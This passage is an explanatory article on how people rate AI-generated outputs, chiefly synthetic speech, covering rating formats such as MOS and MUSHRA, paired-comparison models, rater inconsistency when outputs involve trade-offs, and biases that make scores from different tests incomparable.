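# Human ratings of generated outputs, and why they become unreliable when the outputs are hard to compare

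## How people are asked to judge generated outputs

In human evaluation, people score AI-generated outputs or choose between them. The outputs may be spoken sentences, written answers, pictures or pieces of music. Researchers publish the results as evidence that one system beats another, and developers use them to train new systems.

People judge these outputs because the tasks have no answer key. A program can mark a multiplication by checking it against the right product, but it cannot check a spoken sentence this way. Ten actors reading the same line aloud will differ in pace, pitch and stress, and all ten readings may be good. A synthetic reading that resembles none of them may also be good. Much the same is true of a summary of an article or a picture of a harbour.

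Some parts of quality can be checked. To test whether speech is intelligible, an experimenter can have listeners type what they heard and count the wrong words. The Blizzard Challenge, a yearly comparison of speech systems, uses word error rate for intelligibility and opinion scores for naturalness, according to SynSIG, the speech synthesis interest group of the International Speech Communication Association. Opinions are easy to collect when one voice is clear and the other buzzes. When both are good, or each is good in a different way, a rater (anyone who scores or compares outputs) may give different answers on different days, and the average of many such answers can look more exact than it is.

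### A small listening test, step by step

*PashtoTTS-Bench* (2026), a protocol for testing Pashto text-to-speech systems, includes a listening test small enough to follow from beginning to end.

The protocol first selects 50 sentences from a larger set to cover sounds that matter in Pashto, such as retroflex consonants. This choice limits what the test can detect. For example, Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025) write in *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, a guide for reviewers of speech papers, that a team that claims to have improved the pronunciation of certain words has to include those words in the test.

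Every system then reads the same sentences, which gives 50 clips per system. Differences in volume affect how natural a clip sounds, so Cooper and colleagues advise taking care with loudness. If the systems use different voices, raters may be scoring how much they like the speaker. The clips get neutral file names so that raters can't tell which system made them.

The Pashto protocol calls for 16 native speakers as raters. It accepts 12 for a pilot, but any table of scores from fewer than 16 people must be labelled "preliminary". Even 16 is a small panel. *Are we using enough listeners?* (Wester, Valentini-Botinhao and Henter, 2015) found that one naturalness test needed more than 30 listeners for a stable result. Many teams recruit online instead. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that sets telephone and broadcasting standards, gives guidance for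 such tests in *Subjective evaluation of speech quality with a crowdsourcing approach*. The raters listen at home on their own equipment, so the experimenter loses some control. *Evaluating Long-form Text-to-Speech* (2019) dropped every rater who was not wearing headphones.

The Pashto raters read the instruction "Rate how natural the speech sounds, as if from a native target-language speaker". The instruction also tells them to disregard mispronunciations and content errors. They answer on a scale from 1 to 5, with the points labelled bad, poor, fair, good and excellent.

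The wording of a rating task can give raters conflicting guidance. *NüshuVoice* (2026), which concerns synthetic speech for Nüshu, an endangered script and tradition of women in southern China, has raters score naturalness and intelligibility separately. It tells them to ignore whether the content is correct when they score naturalness. Yet both questions use the same labels, and a score of 2 means "difficult to understand or clearly unnatural". If a clip sounds fluent and human but a rater cannot make out the syllables, the instruction supports a high naturalness score while the label supports a 2. Cooper and colleagues also call naturalness an underspecified concept, and note that papers often report "naturalness" when the question raters answered used other words.

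Clip order also matters, because if every rater hears the same sequence, nobody can tell whether the scores reflect the clips or the sequence, as ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015) explains. The Pashto protocol divides its raters among four counterbalanced forms, which are versions of the questionnaire ordered so that no system benefits from its position. Larger tests use random assignment instead. In *Evaluating Long-form Text-to-Speech*, most clips were sent in blocks of ten to randomly assigned raters until each clip had eight ratings. Raters could also give half points, because the team found that these separated systems slightly better near the top of the scale.

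The last step is arithmetic. Suppose eight raters give one clip the scores 4, 4, 5, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 3. The sum is 32, and the mean opinion score (MOS) of the clip is 32 / 8 = 4.0. The MOS of a system is the average over all its clips. With *n* clips and *m* ratings for each, and *r*ᵢⱼ for the *j*-th rating of clip *i*, that is

MOS = (1 / *nm*) · Σᵢ Σⱼ *r*ᵢⱼ

If 50 clips get eight ratings each, a single published score summarizes 400 judgements. That score is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other systems in the same test. Cooper and colleagues warn that biases that depend on a test's context make scores from separate tests incomparable.

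### Other ways of putting the question

The five-point test is called absolute category rating because the rater judges each output by itself. In most other formats, the rater compares outputs.

| Format | What the rater gets | What the rater does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute category rating | One output at a time | Gives a score from 1 to 5 | MOS |
| Graded comparison | Two outputs | Says how much better or worse one is than the other, from −3 to +3 | Comparison MOS (CMOS) |
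| A/B preference test | Two outputs | Says which is better; some tests allow a tie | Share of choices for each |
| ABX test | Outputs A and B, and a third item X | Says which of the two X matches | Share of answers for each, or share correct |
| Best-worst scaling | A small set, often four | Picks the best and the worst | Times picked best minus times picked worst |
| MUSHRA | All systems' versions of one item, with a reference | Sets a slider from 0 to 100 for each | Average or median per system |

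The scale behind CMOS was already in use in a 1990 broadcasting recommendation (ITU, 1990): 3 for "much better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better", 0 for "the same", and matching negative scores for "worse". If eight raters compare clip A with clip B and answer +1, 0, +1, −1, +1, 0, 0 and +2, the CMOS is 4 / 8 = 0.5, halfway between "the same" and "slightly better". A would not necessarily score half a point more than B in a five-point test, because grades from direct comparison and differences between absolute grades are generally not equivalent and may give different results (ITU, 2003).

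An A/B preference test is simpler for the rater but records less information. If twelve out of twenty raters choose A, then A scores 60%, whether those twelve found A far better or could barely hear a difference. Chatbot developers use the same format with text, where a person reads two answers to the same question and picks one.

In the ABX test audio engineers use, X is a copy of either A or B, and the rater says which. A rater who cannot hear the difference will be right about half the time, so the test shows whether the difference is audible but doesn't show which output is better. Speech researchers also use a variant in which X is a recording of a particular speaker, and the rater says which of two synthetic voices sounds more like that person.

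Best-worst scaling asks raters to pick the best and worst outputs in a set, which gives more information per answer. Four outputs form six pairs. If a rater picks A as the best and D as the worst, then A beats B, C and D, and both B and C beat D. These two choices give the order of five of the six pairs, all except B and C.

MUSHRA stands for "MUlti Stimulus test with Hidden Reference and Anchor". The ITU designed it to measure how much audio coding degrades a recording. The rater sees a row of sliders and can switch at will between the original recording, labelled as the reference, and the processed versions. Hidden among these are an unlabelled copy of the original and at least two muffled copies, called anchors. One anchor keeps only the frequencies below 3.5 kHz, and another keeps only those below 7 kHz. A test of eight systems with two anchors therefore gives the rater twelve signals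 to switch between. The hidden signals serve as a check on the rater. The ITU's rules exclude the results of anyone who scores the hidden original below 90 on more than 15% of the test items.

Researchers present all the versions together because raters can otherwise miss small differences. If raters compare system A with the original, and at another time compare system B with the original, both may seem far from it and get similar scores, even though the same raters would agree that A is better if they heard the two together.

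This design doesn't suit speech synthesis well. The ITU prefers anchors that resemble the faults of the systems under test, but a muffled recording doesn't resemble speech with misplaced stress or pauses. Cooper and colleagues say that no true MUSHRA test exists for synthetic speech because there are no anchors for it. They use the term "MUSHRA-like" for tests whose scores are as relative as a MOS.

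A live A/B test is different from an A/B preference test, in which people say which of two outputs they prefer. In a live test, a company randomly gives users of a product one of two versions, then compares how long each group listens, how many users come back and how many cancel. Each user hears only one version, and nobody is asked about its quality. The live test measures behaviour, which depends on many things besides quality. A voice that wins a preference test can lose a live test, for instance because people like it in a ten-second clip but tire of it within an hour.

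### From telephone lines to synthetic voices

The MOS comes from telephone engineering. Before anyone used it for synthetic speech, people sat in quiet rooms and graded how a call sounded. The standard text is ITU recommendation P.800, *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996), which is still in force. Its predecessor, ITU's P.80 (1993), had the same title and already included an annex on absolute category rating, and the 1996 text added one on graded comparison.

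These engineers cared about the faults of a telephone line. P.800 covers echo, delay, distortion from low bit-rate encoding, and sidetone, which is the sound of the caller's own voice in the earpiece. For devices that produce speech themselves, ITU refers readers to a separate recommendation, P.85. A telephone test assesses damage to a human voice, so "quality" fairly plainly means how much of the original came through. A synthetic voice has no original to compare it with. Researchers in speech synthesis kept the five-point scale and the averaging, but commonly changed the question from quality to naturalness.

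*A review on subjective and objective evaluation of synthetic speech* (Cooper, Huang and colleagues, 2024) traces listening tests from early laboratory studies of comprehension to the large online MOS tests of recent years. The Blizzard Challenge, which began in 2005, did much to standardise these tests. *Measuring a decade of progress in Text-to-Speech* (King, 2014) describes how it ran. Typically 10 to 20 teams built a voice from the same recordings, synthesised the same unseen sentences and sent in the results, which the organisers played to a panel of usually more than 500 listeners. All the systems used the same speaker so that listeners could not simply vote for the speaker they preferred.

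That consistency made systems comparable, but it also led researchers to use the test out of habit. In *Hot topics in speech synthesis evaluation*, Bailly, André and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers sometimes run the standard test without tying it to any hypothesis. They think a single quality scale may have been enough when systems were poor and differed widely, but is no longer enough for voices that narrate audiobooks, make station announcements or hold conversations, where good speech means something different in each role.

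### Reliability and validity

A rating can lack reliability or validity. Reliability is how consistently a repeated measurement gives the same result. ITU defines a single rater's reliability as the closeness of their repeated ratings of the same item. Validity is how well a measurement captures the quality it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is reliable but not valid.

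In the first decade of the Blizzard Challenge, a speech synthesis competition, there were two main ways of building a voice. Unit selection joins fragments of recorded speech. Statistical parametric synthesis fits a model to the recordings and uses a program called a vocoder to turn the model's output into sound. King reports that in every Challenge the system with the highest naturalness scores used recorded fragments. This result held across different listeners, recordings and competing teams, which makes it stronger evidence than repeating one test would have been. But when listeners had to write down what they heard, they were generally more accurate with the statistical voices, which they had scored as less natural.

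So someone who used naturalness scores to choose a voice for emergency announcements would have picked the wrong kind of voice, and would have done so again the next year, because the scores were reliable but were not a valid measure of intelligibility. The organisers avoided this mistake by testing intelligibility separately. The same scores may have been good evidence about naturalness, so validity depends on how a score is used as well as on the score itself.

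### Scores from models

Cooper (2025), in *Progress and Challenges in DNN-based Objective Quality Assessment of Synthesized Speech*, attributes the growing interest in automatic substitutes for listening tests to the time and money the tests require. Developers train a model called a score predictor on outputs and their human ratings so that it can estimate the rating of a new output. The estimate is called a predicted MOS. Cooper and colleagues insist on the word "predicted" because the number is not a person's opinion, and ITU (2016) terminology also distinguishes human scores from model scores. A reward model is a score predictor whose output is used to train another model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, people compare pairs of answers and developers fit a reward model to their choices. Developers then adjust the chatbot so that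 its answers get higher scores from the reward model, which replaces the human raters at this stage.

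## Why some pairs of outputs are hard to compare

A rater who prefers clip A to clip B today may prefer B next week, although neither clip has changed. Because a single choice is a noisy measurement, an experimenter wants to know how often the rater would pick A over many tries. That depends on how far apart the clips are in overall quality and on how much the rater has to weigh one attribute against another to decide.

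### The size of the gap

The American psychologist Louis Thurstone gave this idea a mathematical form in 1927. Suppose output *x* has a quality *u*(*x*) on some hidden scale. Each time a rater hears *x*, the impression it leaves is *u*(*x*) plus a random error *e*(*x*), because attention wanders and different words stand out. The same goes for *y*. The rater picks *x* whenever

*u*(*x*) + *e*(*x*) > *u*(*y*) + *e*(*y*)

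which is the same as *e*(*y*) − *e*(*x*) < *u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*). In other words, the rater picks the better output unless the errors favour the worse one by more than the gap in quality.

Thurstone assumed that the errors follow a bell curve. In the best-known version of his model, which *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) describes under the name Case V, the errors have the same spread σ for every output and are unrelated to each other. The difference between two such errors is also bell-shaped, with a spread of σ√2, so

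P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ( (*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)) / σ√2 )

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. In units of σ√2, a gap of 2 gives *x* 98% of the choices, a gap of 1 gives 84%, a gap of 0.5 gives 69% and a gap of 0.1 gives 54%. At a gap of zero the share is exactly 50%. The errors stay the same size while the gap shrinks, so they decide more and more of the choices, until the rater might as well flip a coin.

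Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a very similar model in 1952, unaware that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had worked it out in the 1920s to rank chess players. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect more than twenty ways of arriving at it. One of the simplest, from 1955, starts with odds. Suppose raters prefer A to B by 2 to 1, and B to C by 3 to 1. If odds multiply along the chain, raters will prefer A to C by 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. Multiplying odds means adding their logarithms, and quantities that add up in this way behave like distances along a line. Each output can then have a position *u* on the line, with

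log( P / (1 − P) ) = *u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)

Solving for P gives the Bradley–Terry model:

P(*x* preferred to *y*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function. It also equals 50% when the gap is zero, and a gap of 0.1 raises it by only 2.5 percentage points. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually look very similar once fitted to data.

In *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, Cattelan (2012) writes both Thurstone's model and the Bradley-Terry model as P = F(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)), where F is the cumulative bell-curve function for Thurstone and the logistic function for Bradley and Terry. Her running example is a survey of 303 economics students in Vienna, who chose between pairs of universities for a semester abroad. Between London and Paris, 186 students chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference. If each undecided student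 counts as half a vote for each city, London's share is 66%. Thurstone's model, fitted to all 15 pairs of universities at once, also gives 66%.

### Trade-offs between qualities

In these formulas, any two pairs with the same gap are equally hard to judge, which is doubtful for speech. Most people can quickly say which of two otherwise identical clips has less hiss. But they may struggle to choose between a warm voice that rushes and a cold one that is well paced, even if the gap in overall quality is just as large.

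Similar outputs are easier to compare, partly because a rater's errors on them are related and more of the error cancels. If two clips share a voice that a rater finds grating today, the rater will think less of both, and that error cancels in the comparison. When the errors are unrelated, the standard deviation of their difference is σ√2, where σ is the standard deviation of each error. When they have a correlation of ρ, it is σ√(2(1 − ρ)). At ρ = 0.9, this is a little under a third of the value for unrelated errors.

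Economists who study choice have built this into a more general formula, which divides the gap by a measure of how dissimilar the two options are:

P(*x* preferred to *y*) = F( (*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)) / *d*(*x*, *y*) )

In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) define *d* for options with several features. They weight the difference on each feature by how much the feature matters, then add up the absolute values. The gap is the same sum with the signs kept, so advantages and drawbacks offset each other.

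Here is how that works for two pairs of speech clips, with invented numbers and a logistic F:

| | Clips that differ only in noise | Clips that differ in voice, pace and emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Where *x* is better | Less hiss: +0.4 | Voice: +1.0; emotion: +0.65 |
| Where *x* is worse | Faint clicks: −0.1 | Pace: −1.35 |
| Gap, *u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Dissimilarity, *d* | 0.5 | 3.0 |
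| Gap divided by *d* | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Chance that a rater picks *x* | About 65% | 52.5% |

Clip *x* is better by the same amount in both pairs, but out of twenty choices, raters would on average choose it 13 times in the noise pair and only 10 or 11 times in the other.

If *x* had no clicks, it would be better in one respect and worse in none, so the rater would have nothing to trade off and the gap would equal *d*. The logistic function then gives only a 73% chance that the rater picks *x*, which seems low for such an easy choice. Shubatt and Yang use a different curve, which comes close to 100% at that point and allows only for occasional mistakes.

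They tested the idea online by giving each person 50 choices, ten of which came up twice. In one experiment, participants picked phone plans for an imaginary customer whose data use they knew. The plans had two to four kinds of charge, such as a monthly fee and a price per gigabyte, and one plan always cost less in total. When the plans involved almost no trade-offs, people contradicted their earlier choice about 5% of the time. For the plans with the most severe trade-offs, the rate was more than four times as high. People also made more mistakes on these plans, took longer and felt less sure.

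Choices between payments at different dates followed the same pattern, and the contradiction rate rose fourfold from about 5%. For lotteries, Shubatt and Yang used existing data on nearly 10,000 choice problems, in which the rate rose from 16% to nearly 30%. The lottery participants saw the repeated problem immediately after first answering it, so they had little time to forget their first answer.

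Close calls would also produce contradictions, so their effect is easy to confuse with that of trade-offs. Shubatt and Yang therefore compared problems while holding the gap in value constant, and the effect of trade-offs remained. This check is most convincing for the phone plans, where the gap was a known sum of money. For lotteries and delayed payments, they had to estimate the gap from people's choices.

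Nobody in these experiments judged a generated output, so applying the results to speech, text and pictures is an inference from other kinds of choice. Trade-offs may well matter at least as much for generated outputs, because a patient person can work out what a phone plan costs, but a listener can't calculate how much warmth in a voice makes up for a rushed ending.

In *Compare without Despair*, Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024) had 30 raters compare summaries by two language models. For each source text, a rater judged five pairs, each with new summaries from the same two models. On 100 news articles, raters chose the same model in all five pairs only 46% of the time. That is far better than the roughly 6% expected from coin flips, but it means the verdict often depended on which summaries the rater happened to see.

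Ghosh and colleagues also measured how much more a model's summaries resembled each other than they resembled the other model's. A larger difference made the models easier to tell apart. Raters were more consistent when the difference was larger, whereas the trade-off account predicts that raters become less consistent as outputs become less alike.

But that prediction holds only when the gap in quality stays the same, which it probably didn't in Ghosh and colleagues' study. Their most distinguishable pair was GPT-3.5 and FLAN-T5-XXL, which differ in capability, so the gap was probably larger there too. Outputs that differ more can be easier to judge if one of them is also much better. For example, if the gap grows from 0.1 to 1.5 while *d* grows from 0.5 to 3, the ratio of the gap to *d* rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and the better output's share rises from 55% to 62%.

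### Wavering raters or different tastes

If 60% of raters choose A, each rater may be wavering, with a 60% chance of choosing A, or 60% of them may always choose A while the rest always choose B. Si (2026) argues in *Is Complexity the Problem?* that researchers who pool many people's choices can mistake different tastes for difficult comparisons. She reanalysed two existing datasets, one in which 31 people chose between snacks and another of 192,000 judgements about which of two distorted pictures looks more like the original.

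In the snack data, 84% of people chose KitKat over M&M's, and 58% chose M&M's over Fruit Snacks. If a single scale of quality explained these choices, KitKat would be further above Fruit Snacks than above M&M's, so at least 84% should have chosen it over Fruit Snacks, but only 61% did. Chocolate and fruit sweets may be hard to compare, or perhaps about half the group always wants chocolate and the other half always wants fruit.

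Si counted how often groups of three options broke the single-scale rule, and how many of these cases each explanation could account for:

| | Snacks | Distorted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Break the rule | 41.8% | 29.8% |
| Still unexplained if some pairs are harder to compare, with *d* acting as a distance | 10.7% | 3.4% |
| Still unexplained if people have different tastes | 0% | 0.1% |

Different tastes fit the data better, but an explanation can fit well simply because it allows many patterns of choice. Si therefore also calculated what share of random choice patterns each explanation allows. For three options, different tastes allow 67%. A loose form of comparison difficulty, in which *d* need not act as a distance, allows 75% and also fits the real data less well, so Si concludes that different tastes are the better explanation on both measures. The stricter form in the table, which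 is the kind Shubatt and Yang use, allows only 50%. It leaves more of the real data unexplained than different tastes do, but it also rules out more patterns, so the advantage of different tastes over this form is less clear.

A 60–40 vote on two voices is weak evidence that the voices were hard to compare because, as Si argues, the voters may just have different tastes. To find out, an experimenter has to ask the same people to compare the same pair again. Differences in taste between people can't explain the phone-plan result, since those people contradicted their own earlier choices.

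### Asking the same person again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which 87 people judged pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. In each pair, a model had written one answer with access to stored facts about the person and the other without. Three days later, ten of the participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First choice | Preferred the same answer three days later | Share |
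|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Thurstone's model predicts this direction, since people should repeat a choice more often when they feel a larger gap. The 68% could arise even if only 20% of first choices were mistakes, rather than 32%. A rater who has an 80% chance of picking the answer they really prefer, on both occasions and for every pair, will pick the same answer twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Someone who flipped a coin would do so 50% of the time, or less if they sometimes answered "about the same" the second time. The figure for "slightly better" is not far above this coin-flipping rate.

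Ten people and 75 comparisons make a very small sample. If every comparison were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 41% to 74% for "slightly better" and about 60% to 84% for "much better". These intervals overlap, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The real uncertainty is probably larger because the same ten people made all 75 comparisons.

The pairs were also unusual because, for each person, the team had a language model screen 100 pairs and keep the 15 where the stored facts made the most substantial difference. Raters often had to decide whether a more personal answer was worth having, and this kind of trade-off might make choices unstable. Pairs drawn at random could give a higher or a lower figure.

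Other checks have found more consistent raters, though these checks measured different things. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a large multilingual evaluation of language models, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the two answers swapped. Over 90% of the human verdicts stayed the same, so the side an answer appeared on seldom decided the verdict, but this did not test whether preferences last for days. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people scored the similarity of two answers on a five-point scale, then scored some pairs again in reverse order after a substantial delay. All the new scores were within one point of the originals. However, people may find it easier to judge similarity than to decide which answer is better, and a one-point change can matter a good deal in a preference test, where it separates "slightly better" from "about the same".

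### What raters fall back on when unsure

When two outputs are hard to compare, something unrelated to quality can tip the choice. A simple way to represent this is to add a term *b* for the irrelevant cue:

P(*x* preferred to *y*) = F( (*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)) / *d*(*x*, *y*) + *b* )

Statisticians have extended the Bradley–Terry model in much the same way to allow for home advantage in baseball. Suppose *b* is 0.2 and F is logistic. If the gap divided by *d* is 3, the cue raises *x*'s share from 95% to 96%. If the two outputs are equally good, it raises the share from 50% to 55%, which is about six times the increase before rounding.

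The order of presentation is one such cue. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a collection of human judgements of chatbot answers, raters favoured the answer they saw later by 5.1%, possibly because it was fresher in their minds. The effect is small, and counterbalancing the order cancels it on average.

Individual raters can favour one side much more strongly than the average suggests. *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation* (2016) analysed 14,011 comparisons by 94 people who judged age from photographs. The ten most biased raters all clicked one side most of the time, and some clicked it every time. Those who never switched were probably not looking at the pictures, so their clicks can't show which pairs were hard to compare.

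*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) measured how order affects a single rater by showing people 15 pairs of answers and then the same pairs reversed. A rater who picks the first answer both times is choosing by position, because reversing the pair changes which answer comes first.

The effect of length is harder to isolate. The same researchers counted how often people preferred the longer answer, but people may have preferred it because it contained more useful information. Ghosh and colleagues list length among the factors that earlier work found to correlate spuriously with human judgements. To show that length itself sways people, an experimenter would need pairs of answers that differ only in padding. Loudness raises a similar problem in speech tests, but the experimenter can simply match the levels beforehand.

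Unsure raters can also call a tie if the test allows it. When both answers in a *PARIKSHA* comparison contained made-up facts, people still picked a winner 53% of the time, and a language model acting as judge did so 87%. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 148 of the 821 judgements that passed the quality checks were ties, although the team had chosen pairs with substantial differences.

Raters can give two answers the same score and still prefer one of them. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, people had a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs whose two answers had the same helpfulness score. In some of these pairs, the difference between the answers may have been too small to show up on a five-point scale.

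A tie can mean that the rater notices no difference that matters, or that the differences are obvious but hard to weigh against each other. There is a hint of this distinction in Cattelan's student survey. Students split almost evenly between Milan and St. Gallen (135 to 140) and between St. Gallen and Barcelona (144 to 134), and only 8% to 9% had no preference. The vote between Milan and Barcelona was also fairly close (104 to 132), yet 22% had no preference. Cattelan's model assumes that people report a tie whenever the difference they feel is close enough to zero. With her estimates, it predicts that about 12% would have no preference in each of the three pairs. Perhaps many students saw Milan and Barcelona as similar and did not mind which they got, while fewer were indifferent between a small Swiss city and a large Mediterranean one.

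## What a mean opinion score can and cannot show

When raters split evenly between two outputs, they may have noticed no difference, or they may have noticed large ones and weighed them differently. A mean opinion score can also hide how much scores vary. If every rater gives system A a 3, while half of system B's scores are 1s and half are 5s, both systems have a mean opinion score of 3.0. The standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average, is 0 for A and 2 for B, the maximum on a five-point scale.

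Publishing the standard deviation would show that B's scores are split, but not why. Half the raters might love the voice and half might hate it, in which case each clip averages 3 and each rater's own average is 1 or 5. Or the raters might all agree that B reads half its sentences perfectly and garbles the rest, in which case each rater averages 3 and each clip averages 1 or 5. Offering users a second voice would help if tastes differ, but it wouldn't fix garbled sentences. *Practical & Contextual Speech Synthesis Evaluation* (Pine, Lothian and colleagues, 2025) makes the related complaint that standard MOS results don't give researchers enough detail to find the source of errors.

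### The dispute over averaging labels

Averaging the numbers assigned to the labels treats the step from "fair" to "good" as equal to the step from "good" to "excellent".

Critics object that the labels have an order but no known distances between them, which makes the scale ordinal. Cooper and colleagues classify both MOS and MUSHRA scores as ordinal. They recommend statistical tests that use only the order, such as the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks all the scores for two systems together and checks whether one system's scores tend to rank higher. The distances may well be unequal. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, cite a review of listening tests that lists uneven spacing between the labels as a source of bias and notes that the spacing may vary by language.

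Uneven spacing between rating labels can change which system wins. Suppose every rater calls system C "good" (4), while 60% call system D "excellent" (5) and 40% call it "fair" (3). D wins by 4.2 to 4.0. But if "good" is closer to "excellent" than to "fair" and should count as 4.4, C wins by 4.4 to 4.2.

To see when this can happen, let *p*ₖ be the share of scores at or above label *k*, and *g*ₖ the distance from the label below it. If "bad" has the value *v*, then

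average = *v* + *g*₂*p*₂ + *g*₃*p*₃ + *g*₄*p*₄ + *g*₅*p*₅

D's lead over C is 0.6*g*₅ − 0.4*g*₄, so D scores higher only if the step from "fair" to "good" (*g*₄) is less than 1.5 times the step from "good" to "excellent" (*g*₅).

The formula also gives a good reason for averaging. Whatever the distances between labels, one system's average is higher than another's if its share of scores at or above each label is at least as large, and is larger for at least one label. The spacing can reverse the order only when each system has the larger share at or above some label, as C and D do.

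Defenders of averages can also point out that rank tests ignore how bad a failure is. A random score for D is higher than a random score for C 60% of the time. That would still be true if all of D's "fair" scores became "bad", but D's MOS would drop to 3.4 and few developers would still want D. Cooper and Yamagishi use both kinds of statistic. They call the scale ordinal, report averages, and then test the differences with the Mann–Whitney U test. When a team publishes the full distribution of scores, readers can try other plausible spacings between the ratings and see whether the systems stay in the same order.

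### How the other systems in a test change a score

A score would depend on what else the raters heard even if everyone agreed on the distances between labels, because people tend to use the whole scale whatever the range of quality in the test. This is known as range-equalizing bias.

As an extreme case, suppose quality runs from 0 to 100 and raters always give the worst system in a test a 1 and the best a 5. In a test that covers the full range, systems with qualities of 80 and 90 score 4.2 and 4.6. In a test whose systems all lie between 75 and 100, the same two score 1.8 and 3.4. Both scores are lower, and the gap between them is four times as wide.

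Cooper and Yamagishi measured how much real raters do this. They started with BVCC, a collection of clips from 187 systems that 304 raters had scored in a single test. The clips include synthetic voices from more than a decade, voice conversion (which makes one speaker's recording sound like another person), and natural speech. Each source of natural recordings counts as a system.

They sorted the systems by their original MOS and repeatedly kept the best half, which gave four new tests with 93, 46, 23 and 11 systems. 200 native English speakers rated overall quality from "very bad" to "very good", and each took part in only one test. The number of clips per system doubled whenever the number of systems halved, so each rater heard roughly 180 clips.

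| Systems in the test | Raters | Ratings per system | Significantly different pairs among the top 11 | Rank correlation with the original test, top 11 | Largest fall in any system's MOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (original) | 304 | 304 | 2 | – | – |
| 93 | 64 | 128 | 11 | 0.83 | 1.05 |
| 46 | 64 | 256 | 17 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| 23 | 48 | 384 | 25 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| 11 | 24 | 384 | 25 | 0.31 | 1.28 |

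In the original test, no rater gave any of the top 11 systems a 1. When raters heard only those 11, they gave many 1s, and the score of an entry from the 2011 Blizzard Challenge fell by 1.28 points. But the raters didn't fully adjust their use of the scale, since high scores remained more common than low ones. The largest gain in any of the new tests was only 0.15 points, for recordings of a professional audiobook reader.

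Some scores would fall even without range-equalizing bias, because the systems were chosen by their original scores and a system can reach the top 11 partly by luck. Cooper and Yamagishi suspect that the 2011 entry's original rank was unreliable, because it also came last among the synthetic voices in the test of 23. Still, luck alone can hardly explain a fall of 1.28 points. If individual scores vary by about one point, the standard error (the expected size of the random error) of an average of 304 independent scores is only about 0.06. The real figure is higher because scores for the same clips are not fully independent, but it would have to be many times higher to explain the fall.

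The number of pairs that differed significantly rose from 2 to 25 out of a possible 55, which suggests that the weaker systems in the original test had pushed the best systems' scores closer together. The extra ratings in the smaller tests don't fully explain the increase, because the test of 93 systems found significant differences in 11 of the pairs with fewer than half as many ratings per system as the original.

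The statistical method may explain part of the increase. Cooper and Yamagishi used a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each pair when more pairs are compared. The 187 systems form 17,391 pairs. If the correction covered all of them, the threshold for finding differences among the top 11 was much stricter in the original test than in the test of only those 11.

The smallest test also had only 24 raters, fewer than the roughly 30 that Wester and colleagues found necessary for a stable result. Five of the 11 systems were natural speech, so 30 of the 55 pairs compare a human recording with a synthetic voice. Many of the 25 differences may therefore be between human and synthetic speech, and far fewer between competing synthesizers.

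A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. With 11 systems, a value of 0.31 could easily arise between two unrelated orderings. But the two pairs that differed significantly in the original test did so again, in the same order. The systems that swapped places had not differed significantly in the original test, so their original order was probably mostly noise.

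Adding better systems to a test can also lower the scores of the other systems. In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) took the best representative of each older technology in the 2013 Blizzard Challenge and had raters score these voices alongside four modern systems. The older voices scored a full point lower than they had in 2013. According to Cooper and Yamagishi's summary of the results, the three older systems kept their order, but a significant difference between two of them disappeared.

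Some of that fall may come from changing expectations, since people in 2022 had heard better synthetic voices than people in 2013. But Le Maguer and colleagues later ran four experiments based on the same Challenge, and scores changed when lower-quality or higher-quality systems were present, according to *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, a summary by ADAPT, the research centre where two of them work. Changing expectations can't easily explain why the mix of systems within a test affects scores.

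### Scores from different papers

Comparing MOS values across papers can mislead. The developers of Tacotron 2, a speech system from Google, reported a MOS of 4.53 in 2018. Another team reported 4.20 for the same system in 2020, and a third reported 3.01 in 2022. Cooper and Yamagishi, who collected these figures, note that, taken at face value, they would mean the system had become less natural over the years.

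They then warn that direct comparisons between the three figures are "not at all valid", because the tests had different raters, sentences, training data, configurations, vocoders and rating steps. The decline suggests that range-equalizing bias may be affecting the scores, since researchers compare their systems with better rivals as the technology improves. But it can't prove this, because so much else changed.

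A team whose new system scores 4.3 could claim to have beaten Tacotron 2 by 0.1 points or by 1.3, or to have lost to it by 0.2, depending on which paper it cites. Cooper and colleagues advise authors to include the rival system in their own listening test instead. Cooper notes that researchers also can't merge ratings from separate tests into a larger dataset, because the scores aren't comparable. That is why listeners rated all 187 systems in BVCC together. The problem also affects anyone training a model to predict MOS.

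### Raters, wording and context

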